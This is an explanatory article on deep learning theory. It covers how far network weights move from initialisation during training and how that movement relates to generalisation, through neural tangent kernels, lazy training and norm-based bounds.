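# How far the weights of a deep network move in training, and how well the network generalises

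## How movement of the weights and the generalisation gap are measured

In the theory of deep learning, *distance from initialisation* is the straight-line distance between a neural network's weights before and after training. Some researchers think this distance helps explain why very large networks predict well on data outside their training set. Training often moves the weights only a short way, and a network that ends near its random starting point can have learned only a little that is specific to its training examples. Others reply that networks succeed because of the internal features they learn, and that learning features requires the weights to move. The dispute dates mostly from 2017 and is still open.

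### Weights, training and error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it, its *weights*. It takes an input as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed non-linear function φ to every result, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). With D layers, and leaving aside the constants that most networks also add, the whole function is

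$$f(x) = W_D\,\varphi(W_{D-1}\,\varphi(\dots\varphi(W_1 x)))$$

The final list holds one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the number of units in a hidden layer is its *width*.

Before training, a program fills the matrices with small random numbers, which is called *random initialisation*. Training then usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the program picks a small batch of labelled examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers on the batch are bad. It then computes the gradient g, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way, w ← w − ηg, where η is the *learning rate*. A training run repeats this many thousands of times.

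The *training error* is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. The *test error* is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source that were not used in training. The *generalisation gap* is the test error minus the training error.

A network can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. One that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time on both the training and test sets, so its gap is zero. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) therefore distinguish the gap from performance, noting that classical theory limits the gap, but whether the class of functions contains a good one is a separate and mostly informal matter. They also point out that the gap sometimes cannot be small. If noisy labels make even the best possible classifier wrong on 10% of cases, a network that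 fits its training set perfectly has a gap of at least ten percentage points. In most experiments in this literature, the training error is close to zero, so the gap and the test error are nearly equal.

### Why the number of parameters does not explain the gap

Deep networks usually have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, yet they do well on new examples. The traditional expectation is that such models will memorise the training examples and fail on new ones.

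Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave this puzzle its standard form. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, of which 50,000 are for training. They trained the same networks with the same settings on two versions of the training set, one with the true labels and one with random labels. A small version of the image network Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance level, after training on random labels. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels.

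The architecture, the parameter count and the training algorithm were the same in both runs, so none of them alone can account for that difference. SGD took longer to fit the random labels by only a small constant factor, with no change to the learning rates. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. The usual safeguards against overfitting did not explain much either. When weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images were both switched off, the smaller network's test accuracy on true labels fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

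In the same experiments, a plain network of three fully connected layers, with 1,735,178 parameters, also fitted the true training labels perfectly but got 52.39% on the test set. Two networks of almost equal size therefore had gaps of 14 and 48 points, which is also hard to explain by parameter count. The count can mislead when it is small, too. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, yet varying it can separate any number of suitably placed points in every possible way.

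These networks are a decade old and tiny by present standards, but the puzzle remains. A 2021 republication of the work, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, described much new theory but concluded that a full mathematical account was still some way off. In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues reported that they knew of no theorem linking a property of an individual network, such as small weights, to good generalisation as firmly as classical theory links generalisation to the size of a model class.

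### Bounds, and when they are vacuous

A *generalisation bound* is a proved upper limit on the generalisation gap, computed without test data. It holds with high probability, say 95%, over the random draw of the training set. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives the textbook form, in which the gap is at most a constant times √(p/m) for p parameters and m training examples. For the Inception network on CIFAR-10, √(1,649,402 / 50,000) is about 5.7, so even with a constant of one, the bound only limits the error rate to about 570%. Such a bound is *vacuous*, because no error rate exceeds 100%. With a constant of at least one, the formula gives a vacuous bound whenever there are at least as many parameters as training examples.

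An easier way to get a tight guarantee is to test the finished network on fresh images. With 10,000 of them, its true error is, with 95% confidence, at most about 1.4 percentage points above the measured error. But this doesn't explain why the network generalises. As Nagarajan remarks, it amounts to saying that the network does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. The same calculation is invalid for the training images, because it assumes the network was fixed before the images were drawn, whereas SGD chose the weights to fit those images.

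*Uniform convergence* is the usual way round this difficulty. One fixes a class F of networks in advance and proves that, for most training sets, training error and true error lie close together for every network in the class at once:

$$\Pr_S\big[\text{for all } f \in F:\ \text{error}(f) - \text{error}_S(f) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here S is the training set, error_S is the error on it, ε is the limit on the gap, and δ is the small chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee applies to whichever member of F the training run ends at, however it got there, so ε must be large enough to cover the worst member.

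If F contains every function that an architecture can compute, a bound on the gap that holds for any data must also hold for randomly labelled data, where the gap was 90 points. No such bound is useful for the Inception network. A useful bound needs a smaller class that SGD stays inside when the labels make sense. One candidate is the set of networks whose weights lie within some radius r of their starting values.

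### Measuring from a reference point

Earlier bounds based on weights mostly measured how far the weights were from zero. The bound in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) instead measures how far each layer's weight matrix is from a reference matrix fixed beforehand, and it worsens as that distance grows. The paper proposes the identity matrix as the reference for ResNets, whose layers make corrections to a signal that otherwise passes straight through, and uses zero for the older AlexNet.

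A few months earlier, Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the random initial weights as the reference point, and so obtained an error bound below 100% for networks with many more parameters than examples. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, credit them with this idea and study the distance from the initial weights in its own right.

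Nagarajan and Kolter also explain why zero is a poor point to measure from. Under a common initialisation scheme, the weights of a hidden layer of width H start with a norm of about √H, so wide networks begin far from zero and from one another. An untrained network has a generalisation gap close to zero, because its weights do not depend on the training data. Its distance from initialisation is exactly zero, whereas a complexity measure based on the size of its weights would grow with its width.

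They trained networks with four hidden layers on two small image datasets. The distance after training stayed roughly constant or fell as they widened the layers, except for a slight rise at very large widths, and it grew as they made more of the labels false. A quantity that explains the generalisation gap should behave in both these ways, but they left open whether distance is sufficient to explain it.

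### Measures of movement

The vector w₀ contains all the network's weights at the start of training, and w_T contains them after T steps. The *distance from initialisation* is the Euclidean length ‖w_T − w₀‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights.

The *path length* is the sum of the lengths of the training steps, Σ‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖. It is never less than the distance between the initial and final weights, and it can be much greater if the path winds or doubles back.

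The *step budget* is the sum of the learning rates, Ση_t. It differs from path length because a step of plain SGD has length η times the length of the gradient. If no gradient is longer than G, then

$$\text{distance} \;\le\; \text{path length} \;\le\; G \times \text{step budget}$$

The budget is the crudest of these quantities, but it is known before training starts, which is why some proofs about the stability of SGD rely on it.

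*Layer rotation* (Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2018) introduces a measure of the same name. For each layer separately, it is one minus the cosine of the angle between the layer's weight vectors before and after training. The value is 0 if the layer still points in its original direction and 1 if it has turned through a right angle. Scaling a layer's weights up or down does not change the value.

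Finally, *relative distance* is the distance from initialisation divided by the length of the initial weights. The division matters when comparing networks of different widths, because the initial length grows with width. A hidden layer of width 100 starts with a length of about 10, and one of width 10,000 with a length of about 100, so a move of length 5 is half the starting length in the narrow layer and a twentieth of it in the wide one.

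A made-up layer with only two weights is enough to pull these measures apart.

| Route of the two weights | Distance | Path length | Layer rotation | Relative distance | Length of weights, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) → (1,1) → (0,1) | 1.41 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 → 1 |
| (10,0) → (10,1) → (9,1) | 1.41 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 10 → 9.06 |
| (1,0) → (3,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 → 3 |
| (1,0) → (1,1) → (0,1) → (0,0) → (1,0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 → 1 |

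The route from (1,0) through (1,1) to (0,1) rotates the layer's weights by 90 degrees, but their norm is the same at the end as at the start, so tracking the norm alone would miss the change. The route that starts from (10,0) makes the same net move but rotates the weights only slightly. Tripling the weight in (1,0) gives the largest distance in the table and no rotation. The route that returns to its start has the longest path but ends at zero distance from where it began.

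The table has no column for the step budget because the budget can't be calculated from the positions alone. Two steps of length 1 could come from a learning rate of 1 and gradients of length 1, which gives a budget of 2, or from a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients of length 10, which gives a budget of 0.2.

Even a single measure is hard to compare across models. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and trains by SGD to a perfect fit ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the data, so the length of its weights equals their distance from initialisation. In the 2021 republication, such a model trained on the raw pixels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had weights of length about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Applying a wavelet transform to the images first raised the length to 390 and lowered the test error to 0.6%, so the model whose weights moved further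 did better. But the transform also changed the inputs that the weights multiply, so the two lengths are not really on one scale. The same caution applies to ranking different architectures by how far their weights moved.

Researchers interpret these quantities in roughly three ways. Some hold that the gap is small because SGD ends close to its start when the data contain a real pattern, and the networks near any one start form a small class. Others hold that useful learning needs movement. They cite results such as those of Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, who found on five image tasks that networks with larger layer rotations had higher test accuracy, by up to 30 points, although all the networks fitted their training sets almost perfectly. A third group, including Nagarajan in the later part of the thesis, holds that distance is the wrong quantity because it grows with the size of the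 training set while the gap shrinks, and because it depends on which weights are used to represent the function.

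## Why gradient descent often ends close to its starting weights

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit its training set perfectly with many different weight settings, some near the random start and others far away. The training loss is zero at all of them, but gradient descent still tends to end at a near one because its steps can only go in certain directions. This is easiest to see in a model whose output is linear in its weights, where the distance from the starting weights to the final ones has an exact formula.

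### The nearest perfect fit in a linear model

Suppose there are m training examples with inputs x_i and labels y_i, and that the model's output on example i is

$$f_w(x_i) = f_{w_0}(x_i) + g_i\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The vector g_i is the gradient of the model's output on x_i with respect to the weights. Each entry is the change in output per unit change in one weight, and in a linear model these entries stay constant throughout training. The initial residual r contains the starting model's errors, r_i = y_i − f_{w₀}(x_i). Training reduces the squared loss, which is half the sum of the squared errors.

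The gradient of this loss is a sum of the vectors g_i, each multiplied by the current error on its example. Every step is therefore a linear combination of the g_i, and so is the total displacement, w_T − w₀ = Σ a_i g_i for some numbers a_i. This is also true of SGD, but not of methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

At a perfect fit, g_i · (w_T − w₀) = r_i for every example. Let K be the m × m matrix of inner products of the gradients, K_ij = g_i · g_j. Substituting the sum for the displacement gives Ka = r, so a = K⁻¹r, and the squared distance from initialisation is

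$$\|w_T-w_0\|^2 = a^\top K a = r^\top K^{-1} r$$

No perfect fit is closer to the start than w_T. Any other perfect fit differs from w_T by a vector v that changes no training output, so v is perpendicular to every g_i and hence to the displacement from the start to w_T. By Pythagoras, the other fit's squared distance from the start is rᵀK⁻¹r + ‖v‖². Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, give this argument for linear regression. They add that gradient descent reaches a perfect fit if K is invertible and the learning rate is small enough.

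For a small example, take two weights that start at zero and two training examples with gradients g₁ = (1.414, 0.141) and g₂ = (1.414, −0.141). The gradients are almost parallel, so the model gives the two inputs almost the same output unless the second weight is large. Here

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2.02 & 1.98\\ 1.98 & 2.02\end{pmatrix}$$

K has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.04. To fit a residual of length one along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the weights move a distance of 1/√λ. If both outputs need to rise by 0.707, the first weight moves to 0.5 and the second stays at zero. If one output needs to rise by 0.707 and the other to fall by 0.707, the second weight has to move to 5. A third weight that affected neither output would stay where it started, although any other value would fit the data equally well.

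With more examples, the squared distance is a sum over the eigenvectors v_i of K:

$$r^\top K^{-1} r = \sum_i \frac{(v_i\cdot r)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The large eigenvalues correspond to patterns that many inputs share, and the small ones to differences between inputs that the model treats almost alike. True labels mostly follow the shared patterns, since similar images usually show the same thing, so most of their residual lies along eigenvectors with large λ. The residual of random labels is spread evenly, on average, over all m eigenvectors. In the example above, two random labels of +1 or −1 are equal half the time, and the weights then move a distance of 0.71 to fit them. The other half of the time the labels differ, and the distance is 7.07.

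The eigenvalues also set the speed of training. Each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining residual along v_i by 1 − ηλ_i. With η = 0.25, gradient descent fits the shared part of the example in one step, but needs about 460 steps to remove 99% of the part that separates the two inputs. If training stops after 100 steps, the second weight has moved only 3.2 of the 5 units. So a run that stops early ends closer to its start and has mostly learned the patterns with large eigenvalues.

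Oymak and Soltanolkotabi extended part of this to non-linear models. Suppose that, within a certain radius of the start, the square roots of the eigenvalues of K stay between α and β, and the gradients g_i change slowly enough. Then gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, and the length of its whole path is at most 4β/α times the distance from the start to the nearest perfect fit. A smaller learning rate improves the factor to β/α. The guarantee is weaker when some training inputs are hard to tell apart, because K then has small eigenvalues. For the eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, β/α is 10, so even the better guarantee allows an end point ten times as far away as the nearest fit.

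### Why wide networks come close to the linear case

In a real network the gradients g_i depend on the weights, so K changes as training proceeds. It changes less in a wider network. Consider one hidden layer of width H, with output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h\,\varphi(w_h\cdot x)$$

where w_h holds the incoming weights of unit h, each a_h is fixed at +1 or −1, and the inputs have length one. The factor 1/√H keeps the output at a moderate size at the start, when H random terms of both signs mostly cancel.

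The gradient with respect to one unit's weights is a_h φ′(w_h · x) x / √H, where H is the width. Each entry of K is a sum of H products of two such gradients. Each product is of order 1/H, so the entry is an average over the units and does not grow with H. The distance √(rᵀK⁻¹r) therefore approaches a roughly constant value as the layer widens. This movement is spread over H units, so each moves by an amount of order 1/√H. The length of the initial weights grows as √H, so the relative distance falls.

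Suppose the total distance is 5 and each unit has 100 incoming weights with standard deviation one, so its weight vector starts with a length of about 10. A typical unit then moves by 0.5 at width 100 and by 0.005 at width 1,000,000.

Because the weights move so little, the linear approximation becomes accurate. For a smooth φ, the linear part of the change in output is a sum of H terms of size (1/√H) × (1/√H), so it is of order one. The leading correction depends on the square of each unit's move, so it is a sum of H terms of size (1/√H) × (1/H), which is about 1/√H in total. The outputs can therefore change enough to fit the labels while the gradients hardly change.

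Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved a version of this for fully connected networks of any depth. A kernel is a function that assigns a number to each pair of inputs, often as a measure of their similarity. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) is the inner product of the output gradients at two inputs, so K is the table of its values on the training set. The paper shows that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the NTK at the start of training converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the non-linearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the NTK stays constant during training, and the outputs follow the equation of a linear model with that kernel.

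Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the weights' distance from initialisation stays bounded as the width H grows, for squared loss and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting K. Lee, Xiao and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√H in the input and output layers and as 1/H in the layers between them. It fell faster between hidden layers because those matrices have H² weights, so in this scaling their initial length grows as H, while that of the input and output matrices grows as √H.

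These results use a factor of 1/√H outside the weights. It is more common to leave this factor out and make the initial weights smaller instead. The gradients with respect to the hidden weights are then larger, so a smaller move produces the same change in output, and the distance moved can shrink as the width grows. The two conventions can describe the same function, so anyone comparing absolute distances has to say which one they use.

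### Lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) gave the name *lazy training* to training in which a model follows nearly the same path as its linear approximation around the starting weights until training stops. The weights move so little that the model's gradients barely change, yet the loss falls substantially. Chizat and colleagues argued that the scale of the model's output causes this, and that width matters only through its effect on that scale.

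A model with one weight shows the effect. Let its output be f(w) = α(w² − 1) and the target be 1. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is zero.

| Scale α | Move needed to fit the target | Move predicted by the linear approximation | Change in slope during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.00499 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Multiplying the output by 100 makes a small move enough, and over a small move the curve is almost straight. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derived a general criterion, which says that training is lazy when

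$$\|f(w_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f(w_0)\|}{\|D f(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

The first factor is the initial error, Df is the slope of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²f is the curvature of the outputs. In the one-weight model this quantity is 1/(2α). The criterion is sufficient but not necessary.

Training a network with one hidden layer of H units becomes lazy as H grows, meaning that the weights move little and the network stays nearly linear in them, if the factor in front of the sum over units shrinks more slowly than 1/H, as the usual 1/√H does. With a factor of exactly 1/H, each unit's gradient is so small that the unit has to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the network does not become linear. Small movement therefore depends on this factor as well as on width. Chizat and colleagues found that image networks performed worse when made lazy.

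### A bound computed from the labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used the same distance formula to limit the test error. They studied the one-hidden-layer ReLU network above, trained only its hidden weights by gradient descent on squared loss, and gave those weights very small initial values. The output then starts near zero, so the initial residual is nearly the label vector y. In the limit of infinite width the matrix K has a closed form,

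$$K_{ij} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}$$

which one can calculate from the training inputs without training anything.

Their proof has two steps. Up to terms that vanish for wide networks with small initial weights, the hidden weights end within √(yᵀK⁻¹y) of their start. Then they bounded the *Rademacher complexity* of the networks within that distance, which measures how well such networks can fit random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. For networks within distance B it is about B/√(2m). A standard theorem limits the generalisation gap to roughly twice this number, and the training error is zero, so with probability at least 1 − δ

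$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top K^{-1}y}{m}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(m/(\lambda_{\min}\delta)\big)}{m}}\right)$$

The width does not appear. A network with ten times as many units has the same bound.

The bound can be small for labels that follow a simple rule. Arora and colleagues proved that if the label is a linear function of the input, with a coefficient vector of length one, then √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 3 for any number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the main term is then at most about 0.042. For random labels of +1 and −1, the bound is vacuous on average, as it should be. The average of yᵀK⁻¹y over such labels is the sum of 1/λ_i over the eigenvalues of K. Every diagonal entry of K is 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2 and the sum is at least 2m. The quantity under the square root therefore averages at least 4, and the bound is useful only when that quantity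 is below 1.

Arora and colleagues used two classes from MNIST and two from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each dataset. They trained networks of width 10,000 by gradient descent on all the training images at once until the loss converged. The true labels lined up with the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost uniformly, and the loss fell faster with the true labels. This is an explanation of why networks fit random labels more slowly, as Zhang and colleagues had observed. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/m) and the test error rose along nearly the same curve.

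The theorem does not cover that experiment, however. It requires that K have no zero eigenvalue, which holds if no two inputs are parallel, and three further conditions:

- The width must exceed a polynomial in m, 1/λ_min and 1/δ, divided by the square of the initial scale. An earlier convergence theorem on which the proof builds needs a width proportional to m⁶, which is 10²⁴ for 10,000 examples.
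- The learning rate must be at most of order λ_min/m². Since λ_min is at most 1/2, that is below 10⁻⁸ for 10,000 examples, leaving aside a constant that the theorem does not specify. The experiment used 10⁻³.
- The standard deviation of the initial weights must be at most of order λ_min δ/m, which is below 10⁻⁴ with the same caveat. The experiment used 10⁻².

The formula's agreement with the test error is therefore an empirical finding on four image classes, in a network far narrower than the proof requires. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports that Cao and Gu proved a bound of the same form for networks of any depth trained by SGD, with an extra factor equal to the number of layers.

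### How practical networks compare with the conditions

Later work has made the required widths smaller and more explicit, but they are still far larger than those of any real network. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, describes a bound that grows as m⁴, where m is the number of training examples. For ImageNet, with about a million images, the bound would be 10²⁴ units, while networks designed for such datasets have widths of little more than 10⁴.

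Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a theorem of this kind with every constant written out and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth non-linearity such as tanh, and its proof includes a result that each unit moves by an amount of order 1/√H. The theorem requires a width of 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ for 16 training examples and 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32, depending on the inputs. The width must be this large almost entirely because K has to stay nearly fixed during training. For 16 examples, about 2 × 10⁸ units are enough to bring K close to its infinite-width value at the start.

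Other results also suggest that the bottleneck is keeping the gradients nearly constant. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proves that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays safely above zero once the number of weights between the last two hidden layers is roughly proportional to m, a condition many practical networks meet. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested the requirements on both the eigenvalue and the gradients in a one-hidden-layer network with 16 examples. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of around 500, but the gradients still changed too much at a width of 10⁷. An image network on 400 CIFAR-10 pictures missed the limit by many orders of magnitude, and the gap grew with more data.

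The networks could still have been lazy despite these failures, because the theorems give only sufficient widths, and Wenger and colleagues measured the gradients at random points around the start, not along a training path. In 2019 Lee and colleagues directly compared a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer with its linear approximation. Trained on all of CIFAR-10 with squared loss, the two had similar outputs and accuracy throughout. Lee and colleagues kept learning rates small and noted that the approximation gets worse as the dataset grows.

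*Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) reports that the neural tangent kernel of convolutional networks, measured on 256 training images, generally rotated further from its initial value during training in networks that were deeper relative to their width. This happened even in networks whose initial kernel varied little from one random start to another, so a kernel that is predictable at the start can still change during training.

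The formula rᵀK⁻¹r also assumes squared loss, which reaches zero at finite weights. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the score for the correct answer rises and so never quite reaches zero. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that, under this loss, the kernel of a fully connected or residual network of any finite width cannot stay near its infinite-width value for unlimited training time. If it did, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above zero, and the paper shows that the weights would then grow without bound. A wide enough network can still be lazy for a fixed training time, so the distance the weights move under cross-entropy depends on when training stops. In experiments in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020), momentum, which carries part of each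 step over into the next, and larger learning rates also took the weights further from their start.

Networks much too narrow for the theorems to apply can still end close to their starting weights. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) took a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and set some of the initial weights between them to zero, so that the rest formed the letter "a" when drawn as an image. They trained it with cross-entropy and a learning rate of 0.1 on about 150,000 handwritten symbols. After 1,000 passes through the training set, the letter was still clearly visible. In a network with 256 units per layer it faded, most of all when the training loss suddenly became very large.

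If a letter drawn in the initial weights is still visible after training, most weights changed little compared with their initial size, but the layer may compute something quite different. In an unmarked 512 × 512 layer with the same initialisation, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.044, and the matrix stretches no input by more than a factor of about 2. Suppose training changes every weight by 0.0044, a tenth of that, in a coordinated pattern of signs. The relative distance is 10%, but the change alone stretches one input by a factor of about 2.3, more than the whole initial matrix stretches any input.

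## The capacity argument

The capacity argument applies uniform convergence to the ball of networks whose weights lie within some distance B of the initial weights. The initial weights are drawn independently of the training data, so a proof can fix the centre of the ball in advance. The argument also requires that training ends inside the ball for nearly every training set of m examples from the same source, and that the networks inside the ball cannot fit arbitrary labels.

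Nagarajan and Kolter call a set of weights in which training nearly always ends the *effective capacity*. This set depends on the particular random start, the algorithm and the source of the data. If neither the radius of the ball nor the complexity of the networks inside it grew with width, the argument would explain why a much wider network does not overfit more. Experiments can test whether the radius grows, but showing that the complexity does not grow requires a theorem.

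### How Rademacher complexity gives a bound

The Rademacher complexity that Arora and colleagues bounded has an exact definition for any class F of functions. Toss a fair coin for each training input x_i to get a sign ξ_i of +1 or −1. Find the function in F whose outputs agree best with these signs, and record the average agreement. The complexity is the mean of that number over all possible tosses:

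$$R_S(F) = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^m \xi_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average, and a class that can output every pattern of +1 and −1 has complexity 1.

For a linear model f(x) = w · x with inputs of length one, the calculation is short. Let F contain every w within distance B of the initial weights w₀, and split the sum into two parts:

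$$\sum_i \xi_i\, w\cdot x_i = w_0\cdot\sum_i \xi_i x_i + (w-w_0)\cdot\sum_i \xi_i x_i$$

The term with w₀ averages to zero. The other term is at most B times the length of Σξ_i x_i, which is at most √m on average. So the complexity is at most B/√m, wherever w₀ lies. Magen and Shamir (2023) note in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* that w₀ affects the location of the ball but not its size.

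With 10,000 examples and B = 5, the average agreement with random signs is at most 0.05. A ball would need a radius of at least 100 to contain a fit to every sign pattern with an output of at least 1 on the correct side for each example.

To get from here to an error rate, take a task with two classes, +1 and −1, where the sign of f(x) is the prediction. The *margin* on an example with label y is y f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the network is also far from changing its answer. (With more classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.) Now choose a threshold γ. Count a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a margin above γ, with a straight line between the two. By a standard theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

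$$\text{error}(f) \;\le\; \text{loss}_{S,\gamma}(f) + \frac{2}{\gamma}R_S(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where loss_{S,γ} is the average of this loss over the training set. For the linear model with B = 5, γ = 1 and 95% confidence, the middle term is 0.10 and the last is 0.04. If the model gets every training example right with a margin above 1, it is wrong on at most 14% of new ones.

The theorem requires B to be fixed in advance, but the distance is known only after training. The usual remedy is to prove the bound for the radii 1, 2, 3 and so on all at once, allowing radius k a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)), so that the probabilities add up to δ. This loosens the bound only a little. For a distance between 4 and 5, the last term rises from 0.041 to 0.056.

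Margins are meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Nagarajan explains that multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, so anyone could shrink a bound that divided by γ and ignored the weights. In the bound above, the same multiplication also moves the weights further from their initial values.

### Why the ball has to be centred on the start

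Wide networks start with weights far from zero, which makes a complexity measure from earlier bounds large. The measure is the product of the squared lengths of all the weight matrices. Nagarajan and Kolter show that in an untrained network with D weight matrices and hidden layers of width H, this product grows at least as fast as H^(D−2), up to logarithmic factors. A network with four hidden layers has five weight matrices, so making it ten times wider multiplies the measure by about 1,000. But the untrained network's true generalisation gap stays of order 1/√m at every width, where m is the number of training examples.

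Distance from the start also limits the *spectral norm* of a weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input and often appears in generalisation bounds. The spectral norm of a random initial matrix stays roughly constant as the layer widens, and training can add at most the distance moved. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that if distance does not grow with width, neither does the product of the spectral norms.

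### Distance in trained networks

The distances that Nagarajan and Kolter measured grew with label noise but not with width, apart from a logarithmic rise in some very wide networks. How to interpret this depends on when training stopped, because cross-entropy never reaches zero. On MNIST with cross-entropy, they stopped once at least 99% of the data had a margin of at least 10, so networks of different widths fit the data about equally well, and those trained on noisy labels had nearly memorised the labels.

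Their other runs used squared loss and less uniform stopping points. With true labels, they stopped at a loss of 0.001 on MNIST. They stopped at 0.02 on CIFAR-10, where a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only 0.1 on their scale. With random labels, they stopped at about 10% of the starting loss. Those runs show that noise makes the weights travel further, but not how far the weights would have travelled if the network had fitted the noise completely. The effect of noise was stronger with more training examples. Distance also grew with the size of the training set when the labels were true, which weakens any bound of this kind.

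Nagarajan and Kolter could prove that the ball has a width-independent complexity only for networks without non-linearities. For inputs of length one, the complexity of linear networks with D layers within distance B of a typical random start is at most of order

$$\frac{D\,c^D (B+1)^D}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where c is a constant up to logarithmic factors. The proof strips off one layer at a time. Each layer can stretch the signed sum of its inputs by at most its spectral norm, which is at most a constant plus B. With a ReLU between the layers this no longer works, because a signed sum of rectified values can be much larger than the signed sum of the values before rectification.

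A network of linear layers computes only a linear function of its input, so this is a modest test. Nagarajan and Kolter treated it as a minimum requirement, because if the ball had been too rich even for linear networks, the argument could not have worked for real ones. The bound is also far too large to be useful. With five layers, B = 5 and 60,000 examples, (B+1)^D/√m is about 32, without the other factors.

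### Counting by layers or by units

Bartlett and colleagues had already proved a bound for non-linear networks of any depth. Their main term, for inputs of length one and up to logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt m}\;\prod_{i=1}^{D}\|W_i\|_\sigma\;\left(\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\|W_i-M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

Here ‖W‖_σ is the spectral norm, M_i is the reference matrix of layer i, and ‖W_i − M_i‖_{2,1} is the sum, over the units of the layer, of the distance between each unit's incoming weights and their reference values. The proof replaces each weight matrix with the nearest member of a finite list. Each later layer multiplies the resulting error by at most its spectral norm, so a long enough list keeps the final error small. The complexity of the class then follows from the logarithm of the number of networks that can be built from the listed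 matrices.

They tested the quantity on AlexNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10 by plain SGD without regularisation. The product of the spectral norms tracked the gap closely and was larger with random labels. It kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The margins alone were not enough to distinguish true labels from random ones. But these tests used zero as the reference, so they are not evidence about distance from initialisation.

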